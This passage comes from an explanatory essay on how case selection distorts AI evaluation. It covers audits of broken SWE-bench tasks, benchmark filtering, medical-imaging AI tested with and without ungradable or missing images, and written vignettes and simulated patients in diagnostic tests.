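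The score of 8 per cent on the discarded tasks is far below the 33 per cent on the tasks OpenAI kept, which supports OpenAI's claim that most of the discarded tasks were effectively broken. But a score above zero suggests that some were sound. If the sound ones were as easy as the tasks OpenAI kept, they made up about a quarter of the discarded tasks, and if they were harder, they made up more. Some of the successes may instead have come from a model remembering the published fix.

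### What the filter missed

The filtered set became the standard test of coding agents, and for about a year and a half companies quoted their scores on it when they released new models. In June 2025, Brand and Denain checked 40 of the tasks that none of the five leading agents could solve, and estimated the benchmark's remaining error rate at 5 to 10 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives a higher figure. The company took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4 per cent), or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. All 82 had passed the original three-person check.

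In one task, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. Any solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests start. In another task, the description covers one bug, but the tests also check fixes for two others.

A model that solved every sound task and none of those 82 would score 83.6 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible, and in one case it mentioned a parameter in its written reasoning that the project had added in a later version. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce details of some of the original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test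 with longer tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

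If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best model's score of 80.3 per cent means that it passed at least a third of them. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix will pass, which the engineers counted as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. The February audit was unlikely to find tasks with weak tests, because it looked only at tasks that a model had often failed.

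OpenAI blames the source of the tasks. Developers wrote the issues and tests to collaborate with one another, often over long discussions, not as self-contained exam questions. The company now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. That would make grading cleaner, but inventing suitable tasks is a heavier form of curation than selecting real ones.

### Keeping only what models get wrong

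OpenAI's filter raised scores by removing tasks that models failed. Humanity's Last Exam did the opposite, keeping only questions that all five of its chosen models had failed. This filter also relies on noisy measurements, because a model may fail a question on one attempt and answer it correctly on another.

Suppose a filter removes the questions that one model answers correctly from a set of 1,000. The model always gets 600 right, gets another 200 right half the time, and always gets the last 200 wrong, so it would score 70 per cent on the full set. The filter removes the 600 and about 100 of the uncertain ones, leaving 300 questions. On a second attempt, the model would get about 50 of these right by luck, a score of 17 per cent. A new model that also scores 70 per cent on the full set, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would still score about 70 per cent on the filtered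 set. The filter has created a 53-point gap between two equally good models. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the true gap would be smaller, but it would still favour the new model.

Kelly and colleagues (2026) used a looser filter for *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built the set from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models still answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, so selecting questions that models have failed doesn't guarantee a low score. The score depends on which models had to fail and how many.

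### Work that the benchmarks leave out

People also choose cases when they decide what kinds of work to test, before there is a pool to filter. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government catalogue of 1,016 occupations. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to kinds of work, and its choices agreed with those of human checkers about 90 per cent of the time.

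The tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 per cent of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4 per cent of the test examples and legal work for 0.3 per cent, although the researchers estimate that 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work happens on a computer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmark designers' preference for convenient jobs, where the instructions are easy to state and a program can check the answer. A manager's objectives are often ambiguous, which makes management harder to test.

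Counting examples gives a large benchmark more weight than a small one, regardless of how much attention each receives. GDPval has only 220 tasks but includes tasks from nearly half of the job families in the catalogue. Still, the imbalance is so large that a different way of counting probably would not remove it. In the filter formula, *k* is close to zero for legal work, so we can infer almost nothing about how well an agent would do in a law office from its score on software bugs.

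### Whether rankings survive

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarking. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he argues that benchmarks are reliable for ranking models. Accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings often do. He gives the example of ImageNot, which researchers built from noisy web data to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

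The ImageNet replication supports him. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on the matched set, but the order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Suppose each model has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with average *μ* and spread *σ*. Then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1))

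where Φ is the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a number. If all images are equally difficult (*σ* = 0) and *μ* is 0, models with skills of 1.5 and 1 score 93 and 84 per cent. Choosing harder images, with *μ* at 0.5, lowers these to 84 and 69. Both scores fall, the better model loses less, and the order stays the same. It would stay the same for any *μ* and *σ*.

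The model works because it assumes only one kind of skill and one kind of difficulty. Choosing clearer or murkier goldfish pictures may come close to meeting that assumption. Discarding vague software requests probably doesn't, because an agent that is unusually good at working out what people mean loses its advantage without them. The filter used for Humanity's Last Exam doesn't meet it either, because the exam's questions are especially hard for five particular models. A ranking is also of limited use to a buyer who has only one system on offer and needs to know whether it is good enough.

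Hardt himself doubts that the stable rankings seen on ImageNet extend to language models. The ImageNet models all trained on the same images, whereas language models train on different and mostly undisclosed text, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training text included more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice data before comparing them. He also warns that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the top ones.

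## Removing poor images from medical tests

Once a medical team has chosen its patients, it has to decide what to do with poor images. Many studies of medical AI report accuracy only on gradable images, which are those someone has judged clear enough for a diagnosis. Screening for diabetic retinopathy helps show what these results leave out, because researchers have tested the software both on saved photographs and in working clinics.

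Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause permanent loss of sight if nobody finds and treats it in time. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of 103 million adults with the condition in 2020. Specialists can't examine everyone at risk. Thailand, for example, had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Many countries therefore want nurses to photograph the retina and software to read the photographs.

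### How a retinal photograph fails

The camera photographs the inside of the eye through the pupil. Eye clinics usually give patients drops that widen the pupil, but most screening programmes outside eye clinics use cameras designed to work without drops. The staff darken the room so that the pupil opens by itself, position the patient at the camera and take the picture with a flash. The flash makes both pupils shrink, so the staff have to wait before photographing the other eye.

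A small pupil, stray light or a dirty camera lens can spoil the picture. A cataract, which clouds the lens of the eye, can hide the retina altogether. Six of the 18 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed reported trouble with cataracts or similar clouding. In one of them, software could grade 94 per cent of images from patients under 70 but only 85 per cent from older patients. Failed photographs are therefore not a random sample. Diabetes raises the risk of cataract, so some of the people who most need screening are the hardest to photograph.

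Image quality also depends on the setting. According to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*, researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia found that photographs from nine primary care settings were three times more likely to be unusable than those from two eye clinics. Better procedures can close much of this gap. In another American study in the review, primary care staff, most of whom had never photographed a retina, got usable images from 90 per cent of patients at the first attempt and from 97 per cent when they could use eye drops if necessary. The eye clinics got usable images from 98 per cent.

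### Google's software in Thailand

Google's researchers first tested their software on photographs from Thai screening archives. In the study reported in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), they drew patients at random from a national diabetes registry but excluded anyone whose other retinal diseases made the diabetic damage impossible to grade. A Thai grader, the software or both judged 4,595 of 29,943 images ungradable, about 15 per cent. The main comparison with human graders used 25,326 gradable images. MIT Technology Review, in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), put the software's accuracy at more than 90 per cent, which Google's team called "human specialist level".

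*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied the software's use in 11 Thai clinics. In visits over eight months, the researchers watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses. Google had designed the software to reject images below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images.

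That isn't far above the 15 per cent from the archives, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because human graders had also rejected some of the archive pictures. The consequences of a rejection differed more. A researcher working from an archive could simply leave out a dark photograph, but clinic patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist somewhere else on another day, MIT Technology Review reports. That was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed that a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit it. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

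NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses, worried about the travel and expense, discouraged patients from taking part. Patients who stay away for this reason are missing from both the accuracy figures and any count of rejected photographs.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later tested the software at nine primary care sites, where it gave results while the patients were still there. Its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent for the retinal specialists who read the same images as a safety check. The software found 91.4 per cent of the patients with such disease, and the specialists found 84.8 per cent. This is good evidence that software can keep its accuracy in ordinary clinics.

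The study excluded anyone whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph at all. Of the remaining patients, 31.5 per cent received a referral, and an ungradable image was one of the possible reasons. It is unclear from the study's abstract whether the 94.7 per cent accuracy figure includes patients with ungradable images. If it doesn't, a health ministry should read it as the accuracy for people whose photographs were good enough to grade.

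The specialists also thought the software refused too many pictures. Tran and colleagues report that the specialists agreed with 387 of 602 referrals for ungradable images (64 per cent), and that a separate panel agreed with 236 of 409 (58 per cent).

### What happened to the bad pictures in Denmark

When software rejects a picture, there is no diagnosis to check. In a Danish study, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026), the software rejected none, so its results on bad pictures are available. Staff at ten general practices photographed the eyes of patients with type 2 diabetes without pupil-widening drops. A commercial program called RetinaLyze then counted red spots on the retina. It gives a green result for none, yellow for a few, red for more than three, and grey for a picture too poor to read. About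 six weeks later, on average, staff at an eye clinic widened the patients' pupils and took new photographs, which two eye specialists graded.

RetinaLyze never gave a grey result, but two experienced graders of retinal images found 68 of its pictures (18.6 per cent) ungradable. This was a strict standard, because a picture counted as ungradable if either grader rejected it. Their rate of agreement implies that they disagreed on more than half of the 68.

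The accuracy analysis included 62 of these pictures. The first two rows below show the results Krogh and colleagues calculated with and without them. The last row uses their counts to calculate what would have happened if the software had rejected the same 62 pictures and all of those patients had gone to a specialist.

| Treatment of the 62 ungradable pictures | Diseased eyes flagged or referred | Healthy eyes cleared |
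|---|---|---|
| Let the software read them | 14 of 19 (74%) | 286 of 317 (90%) |
| Leave them out | 12 of 15 (80%) | 230 of 259 (89%) |
| Refer them all to a specialist | 16 of 19 (84%) | 230 of 317 (73%) |

Leaving out the 62 poor pictures raised sensitivity from 73.7 to 80.0 per cent but slightly lowered specificity. Those pictures (the first row minus the second) showed four diseased eyes, two of which the software had flagged, and 58 healthy eyes, 56 of which it had cleared. Overall, it cleared 94 per cent of the poor pictures and 85 per cent of the others.

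A likely explanation is that the software looks for red spots and finds fewer of them in blurred pictures. Most of these patients had healthy eyes, so a green result was usually right. The software was correct on 94 per cent of the bad pictures and 88 per cent of the good ones. Removing the bad pictures therefore lowered its overall accuracy by about a percentage point, even though it improved sensitivity, which matters most in screening.

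These numbers are too small to support much more than that. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, runs from 51.2 to 88.2 per cent with all the pictures and from 51.9 to 95.7 per cent without the bad ones. The whole rise comes from excluding four eyes, two of which the software had flagged. If it had flagged three, sensitivity would have been 79 per cent with the bad pictures and 80 per cent without.

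Both sensitivities may also be too high. Krogh and colleagues excluded from both analyses every image on which the two eye specialists disagreed about whether there was any disease, and they acknowledge that this could make the software seem more accurate than it is. Those eyes probably have faint signs of disease, which software is likely to find difficult too. The results also may not apply to newer software, since RetinaLyze detects only red spots and many current systems also detect other kinds of damage.

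As the last row of the table shows, referring the 62 patients' eyes would have brought two more diseased eyes to a specialist, along with 56 more healthy ones. An intention-to-diagnose analysis, which would count all 62 pictures as errors, puts sensitivity at only 63 per cent. That figure would understate the performance of software that rejected those pictures itself and referred the patients, but it would reasonably describe a clinic that rejected the pictures and did nothing further.

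### Who was missing in Liberia

*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested a smartphone-based camera in the general outpatient department of a hospital in Monrovia. The camera's software checked the quality of each picture immediately, and the operator could retake a poor one up to twice. The study reports a sensitivity of 90.9 per cent and a specificity of 99.7 per cent for referable retinopathy, meaning damage serious enough to need a specialist.

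Those figures cover 1,198 of the 1,589 adults who enrolled. Eye conditions, nearly always dense cataracts, prevented usable pictures of 232 people. Human graders judged the pictures of another 159 ungradable for both eyes. The paper reports that 88.3 per cent of participants had a gradable eye, but that excludes the first 232. Among all the adults who enrolled, the share was 75.4 per cent.

People who already knew they had diabetes were especially likely to be excluded for poor images. Of the 80 who remained after earlier exclusions, 28 (35 per cent) had no gradable eye, compared with 10 per cent of the other remaining participants. The software's specificity was therefore measured mostly on people without known diabetes, whom a diabetic screening programme wouldn't normally invite.

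The sensitivity is 10 out of 11 patients, or 91 per cent, with a confidence interval from 58.7 to 100 per cent. A twelfth patient had an ungradable photograph, but a doctor who examined the eye with the pupil widened found referable disease. Counting that patient as a miss would lower sensitivity to 83 per cent. The disease was found because Sam and colleagues referred people with ungradable photographs for further examination instead of treating them as healthy. But only 218 of the 739 people they referred for all reasons attended, so nobody knows how many of the other 521 had the disease.

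Even with better attendance, the study could have counted missed damage as a correct answer, because the human graders worked from the same photographs as the software. If a photograph didn't show the damage, both could call the eye healthy. The Danish study avoided this by taking new photographs with the pupils widened. Sam and colleagues warn that their figures don't describe the complete screening process.

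### How many images are unusable

Tran and colleagues, drawing on three studies, report that 3 to 24 per cent of images are ungradable in use. Other studies in their review found higher rates. In one, only 69 per cent of photographs were good enough, even though a trained technician took them all in a dark room. In another, the software rejected 36 per cent of the images, more than twice the 16 per cent that an ophthalmologist rejected. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8 to 39 per cent for the Thai programme.

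Well-established programmes with human graders can have lower rates of ungradable images. *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2019) reports an average rate of 9.84 per cent for a network of 40 screening centres around Paris. In Madrid, trained nurses photographed patients and staff scored the images during routine work. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) used these images to test software "in real clinical settings", but included only the 7,195 of 7,454 that were gradable. Removing 3.5 per cent of the images can't have changed overall accuracy by more than 3.5 points. It could have changed sensitivity by more if the disease was common among the discarded images.

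The rate also depends on whether researchers count pictures or people. In *Automatic detection of 39 fundus diseases and conditions in retinal photographs* (2021), software at seven Chinese hospitals and health centres classed 1,362 of 7,529 images, or 18 per cent, as blurred. These came from 341 of the 3,610 patients, or 9 per cent. The patients with blurred images had about four pictures each and the others about two, probably because staff kept retaking pictures of eyes that were hard to photograph.

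Most of these eye studies at least count the images they reject, but in pathology, readers often can't tell how researchers chose the cases. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (McGenity, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 studies of AI that diagnosed disease from scanned microscope slides. The 48 studies whose results could be combined averaged 96.3 per cent sensitivity and 93.3 per cent specificity. But 99 of the 100 studies had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias, or a concern about whether the results would apply in practice.

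A single unclear item was enough to put a study in this group, and the review doesn't show how far any particular score was inflated, so the result is less damning than it sounds. The more serious finding is that details of how researchers selected cases were often ambiguous or missing, so readers of those studies can't put bounds on the scores.

### When rejecting an image is part of the job

A program shouldn't give a result from a medical image that is too poor to read. *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* shows what can happen when a program can't reject images. Health workers in Bangladesh and Uganda photographed the cervix, and the program labelled each picture either red, for further investigation, or green, for no anomalies. Experts checked 285 of the pictures and rejected 38 for problems such as blur, darkness or not showing the cervix properly.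 The program had labelled 20 of those red and given the other 18 a reassuring green.

Refusing bad pictures is a proper function of a medical system, and a test should give credit for it, but only if the system being tested does the refusing. In Denmark, RetinaLyze reached 80 per cent sensitivity with the help of two expert checkers, whom the general practices did not have. Staff at the practices had been told that the software would catch poor pictures, and some relied on it instead of looking for themselves. The camera also showed each picture for only two seconds.

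The count must also include the patients whose pictures the system refuses. Otherwise a company could raise its score by making the software refuse more pictures. If a program answers only for the clearest half of its pictures and gets 98 per cent of those right, it hasn't screened the other half of the patients. An English evaluation of a program called EyeArt handled this well. It covered 30,000 consecutive patients, according to Retinal Physician, and it counted patients as needing referral if human graders couldn't read their photographs. EyeArt flagged 95.7 per cent of those who needed referral by this definition. It cleared only 54 per cent of those who didn't, a figure that is useful for planning how many specialists to hire.

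What happens after a refusal matters just as much. The simplest remedy is to take another photograph while the patient is still in the chair, as in Monrovia, or to widen the pupil with drops. If that fails, a referral protects the patient only if a specialist is available and the patient can get there. Fewer than a third of the people referred in Monrovia attended. After an American clinic in Tran and colleagues' review introduced AI screening, 55 per cent of referred patients attended within a year, compared with 19 per cent of an earlier group. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that poorer countries may not have the specialists to treat the extra patients whom software identifies. They add that nobody has yet proved that software is better than hurried staff at judging which images are ungradable.

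Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company developing rival software, told MIT Technology Review that AI should fit into a process where people discuss uncertainty instead of rejecting it. Google's team moved some way towards this during the Thai fieldwork. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team stopped automatically referring every patient with an ungradable image and asked eye specialists to review the image alongside the patient's medical records first. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it also returned to the country's few specialists some of the work that the software was supposed to do for them.

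## Describing the picture or the patient to the model

Even a clear image has to be interpreted, and many tests of medical AI leave that work to a radiologist and give the model the written findings. Tests about patients often similarly replace the patient with a short written case.

### Written findings in place of the image

A scan of a shoulder shows bone, muscle, fat and fluid, along with many harmless oddities. A radiologist who writes "a well-defined lesion with a thin white rim at the top of the arm bone" has already found the abnormality, ignored everything else and used textbook terms. Naming the disease from that description mostly requires medical knowledge, which language models have plenty of.

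An experiment from autumn 2023 suggests how much written descriptions of images helped early models. In *ChatGPT's diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2024) used 106 quiz cases from the journal *Skeletal Radiology*. They gave GPT-4 each patient's history and the written findings, and it named the right disease in 46 cases (43 per cent). They gave GPT-4V, the version that accepted images, the same histories with the pictures instead of the findings, and it was right in 9 (8 per cent). Working from the pictures, a trainee radiologist got 41 per cent right and a fully qualified one 53 per cent.

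GPT-4 and the trainee did different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 was as good. The trainee had to find the abnormality, while GPT-4 received a description from the "Answer" section of the quiz. Horiuchi and colleagues removed the biopsy results, the diagnosis and the discussion from that text, but whoever wrote the rest presumably knew what the patient had and could mention the features that pointed to it.

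The same problem affects another result. When the two radiologists reviewed the cases again with GPT-4's suggestions, each got six more right, while GPT-4V's suggestions brought no improvement. Some of the gain with GPT-4 may be due to the person who wrote the findings, which GPT-4 was given and the radiologists weren't. In a hospital, a radiologist would have to read the scan before giving the model any such findings.

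In a second experiment, Schramm and colleagues gave GPT-4V difficult brain MRI cases with various combinations of the image, marks on the image, the patient's history and a written description. Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* that GPT-4V was right 69 per cent of the time when it had all four. The description contributed most, followed by the history, and the model did poorly with the image alone.

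Meddeb and colleagues tested five models from late 2024 and early 2025 on 100 brain and spine cases from Radiopaedia, a teaching website, introducing each patient in about nine words on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.0, was right in 35 per cent of the cases, while specialist radiologists averaged 86.2 per cent. Meddeb and colleagues think the short introductions partly explain why the models scored lower than those in earlier studies. That is plausible, but the studies used different cases and models, so nobody can say how much the short introductions lowered the scores.

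### What newer models gain from the picture

Newer models extract more information from images. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 327 questions from the exam that Japanese radiologists take after at least five years of training. Each model answered every question twice, once with the images and once with only the text.

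| Model | Release | Text only (%) | Text and images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 61.5 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 74.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 70.3 | 76.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3 per cent on the exam as a candidate would sit it, with the images. Without them it scored 74.3 per cent, using its medical knowledge and whatever the question and answer options gave away. The difference of 11 points, or 36 questions, is a better measure of its ability to interpret images than either score. The model missed 84 questions without the images, so adding them recovered a little over two-fifths of the marks it had lost. Even the difference may understate this ability, because the model could have recognised the disease in many pictures whose questions it was able to answer without them. GPT-5.1's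 gain of three points with the images may be chance.

To check that the images themselves made the difference, Miki and colleagues paired each of the 94 questions from the 2025 exam with the images from a different question. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83 correctly with the right images, 72 with no images and 65 with the wrong ones. The wrong images would not have lowered its score if it had been ignoring them.

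This is a large change from 2023. Miki's group had earlier tested GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, released that November, on the same exam. It scored 45 per cent, and adding the images didn't help. They now suggest that some leading models may no longer need a person to describe the image, which seems fair for questions of this kind. Horiuchi's 8 per cent should not be used to describe current systems.

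But the exam is a weaker test of reading scans than it appears. Miki and colleagues asked five radiologists who had just passed the 2025 exam to reproduce their answers. They averaged 72 per cent with the images. Their scores are approximate because they were working from memory and notes three months later. The three models from November 2025 scored between 77 and 81 per cent on the same questions *without* the images. A model could therefore probably pass the exam without seeing a scan.

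One question concerned a woman 13 weeks pregnant with a suspected ovarian tumour. The scans showed a cyst containing a lump that looked like cancer, and the right answer was a harmless kind of cyst that can change its appearance in pregnancy. All four models chose it and got the same mark, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the lump, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side of the body. Only Gemini 3 Pro examined the lump and explained why it was probably benign. Two of the five radiologists got the question wrong.

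### Chest X-rays and the wording of the question

Simpler questions can give away even more. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight freely downloadable systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two were language models that received only the question. One of these, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3 per cent, more than two of the five models that received both the question and the picture.

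MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8 per cent on one group of 452 questions about X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around an abnormality. Each question was whether that abnormality was present, so the correct answer was always yes, and a system that said yes to everything would have scored 100 per cent. The choice of cases and the wording of the questions account for nearly all of the model's score, because someone had already found the abnormality and named it in the question.

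Lotfinia and colleagues then kept each question the same and changed the picture. A model that correctly reports fluid around a patient's lung should change its answer when it is given the X-ray of someone without any. Every answer from LLaVA-Med-7B, an older medical model, was yes. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. Three of the models, and a simpler image classifier included for comparison, did respond to the picture's content. Even so, these four kept between 40 and 52 per cent of their correct answers after a swap that should have reversed them.

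When the X-ray was replaced with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,562 questions, citing the lack of a chest. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B still reproduced 64 per cent of its correct answers. The models' confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the abnormal area than when it didn't, so a doctor couldn't use it to tell which answers came from the X-ray.

A fairer score for such questions is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because a system that always gives the same answer can't get more than 50 per cent. On the questions that needed the image, the best model that received images scored 63.4 per cent and MedGemma-27B-text scored 53.0. In a separate test on 200 cases with equal numbers of yes and no answers, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, and the systems scored between 50 and 73.

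These were mostly modest models that anyone can download, and Gemini 3 Pro's results in Japan suggest that the leading commercial models rely more on the images. But the test is easy to repeat, and anyone who reports a score on medical images could also report the scores with the images removed and with the wrong images supplied.

### Choosing the slice

Even in the Japanese exam, somebody had chosen the pictures. Miki and colleagues point out that a working radiologist has to find the important abnormality among many normal images, and that the exam doesn't test this skill.

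The person who picks an image from a CT or MRI scan for a benchmark usually already knows the diagnosis and can choose the slice that shows it best. With MRI, they also choose among several kinds of image, and swelling may be bright in one and invisible in another. Meddeb and colleagues had a specialist pick images that clearly showed the disease, and they acknowledge that this selection is already part of making the diagnosis.

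Picking a relevant slice from a scan is hard to automate. Glöckler and Ropinski trained a program to find the slices of a chest CT that showed a named abnormality, and tested it on blocks of 240 slices. Its first choice showed the abnormality in 23 per cent of the tests, compared with 25 per cent for the best competing program and 10 per cent for a slice picked at random. With ten choices, their program included a relevant slice 56 per cent of the time, but random picking did so 49 per cent of the time, because many abnormalities extend over a lot of slices. An expert who knows the answer can supply a relevant slice every time, which greatly helps a model that is given only one.

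How much choosing good slices raises a model's score depends on how well the model can use them. For the heart MRI test *CardioLens*, researchers chose slices from 585 patients' scans in three ways: at random, by radiologists' rules about which view suits which question, or with a program trained to find informative slices. On questions about individual findings, the method changed most models' F1 scores by two points or less. Two small models, Gemma-4-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, gained about nine points with the trained program. Giving five of the models 128 slices instead of 8 changed their scores by at most 1.3 points.

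This result is only weak reassurance about hand-picked slices, because the models did so badly that a better slice could hardly have helped. Most had F1 scores below 30 per cent for diagnosis. Gemma-4-31B, released in 2026, labelled 53 per cent of normal hearts with a group of heart-muscle diseases that was the most common diagnosis in the collection. It gave the same label to 88 per cent of patients whose real problem was poor blood supply to the heart.

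Diagnosis did improve substantially in all three models tested when the researchers supplied the true findings in a structured written form. The same pattern appeared in 2023 with older models and an easier kind of scan. This also suggests why Wu and colleagues found a clear penalty for giving models every frame and *CardioLens* mostly didn't. A well-chosen slice probably helps a model more if the model can read it.

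### What the author of a vignette has already done

A vignette is a short written patient case in which someone has already gathered and organized the facts. Suppose a man tells his doctor that he has felt ill since his daughter's wedding and blames the prawns. He talks about his back and his boss, and mentions that his urine has been dark only when the doctor asks. A vignette based on him might read: "A 52-year-old man has had nausea, fatigue and dark urine for five days. He returned from a trip abroad four weeks ago. His eyes are yellow. A blood test shows severe liver inflammation."

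Whoever wrote those sentences has already asked about the urine and the trip, looked at the man's eyes, ordered the right blood test, and left out the boss and the prawns. The model has to supply only the last step of the consultation. Every fact that remains is also a hint, because a writer has little reason to mention a trip abroad unless it matters. Even a negative such as "he takes no regular medicines" suggests that medicines were worth considering.

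### Cases revealed in steps

Releasing a case gradually is one way to give a model more of the work. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model first answered questions about the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

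The models often failed more than 80 per cent of the questions about differential diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reported that all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when they had all the relevant information. Together, these results seem to show that AI is very poor at identifying the possible diagnoses but excellent at reaching the final one.

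The 80 per cent failure rate depends heavily on how Rao and colleagues defined failure. The model had to select all the correct options from a list, and it failed the question if it missed a correct option or chose an incorrect one. Suppose a list has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole list right about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it fails about 80 per cent of the questions despite judging most options correctly.

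The models' overall accuracy, which evidently gave credit for partly correct answers, was between 81 and 90 per cent. On that measure, the models scored about 21 points higher on final-diagnosis questions than on differential-diagnosis questions, a substantial difference but far smaller than the failure rates suggest. No doctors took the test, so we cannot know how often a good doctor would have failed by the same rule.

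The 21 points probably come partly from the extra information the models had by the end of a case and partly from the format, since a list with several right answers is harder to get completely right than a single diagnosis. The study can't separate the two effects. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on one answer, but a failure rate alone can't establish that, because a model also fails if it lists too many conditions.

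Rao and colleagues switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and web search to compare them in their basic form, so the newer models might do better in ordinary use. The cases are also public, and some models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores.

Releasing a case in steps also leaves much of the preparation in place. The MSD Manual still specified what the patient would say and which examination findings to include. The model chose tests from the manual's list and didn't have to think of any questions to ask.

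### Making the model ask

In 2025, Shreya Johri and colleagues published CRAFT-MD, which turns vignettes into conversations. A second AI model plays the patient, and the tested model has to question it before giving a diagnosis. GPT-4, released in 2023, got about 82 per cent of the vignettes right when it could read the whole case and choose from a list of answers. Its score fell to about 49 per cent without the list, and to about 26 per cent when it also had to interview the simulated patient.

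The middle figure, 49, matters most because it separates the two changes behind the drop from 82 to 26. The first change has nothing to do with the patient. The second, having to collect the facts, took GPT-4 from 49 to 26, a loss of nearly half its correct answers.

AgentClinic, which Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues introduced in 2024, also makes the model order tests. It turns medical exam questions into consultations in which the model talks to a simulated patient before deciding. Some models' accuracy fell to less than a tenth of what it was on the original questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, did better than the other models in most settings. The extreme drops were in weak models, so I wouldn't use them to predict how a current model would do.

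Simulated patients are cheap and consistent, but they can be unrealistically helpful. A program given the whole vignette will usually answer a question about urine clearly and truthfully, whereas a real patient may be frightened or embarrassed, or may wrongly blame the symptoms on something they ate.

### Members of the public and chatbots

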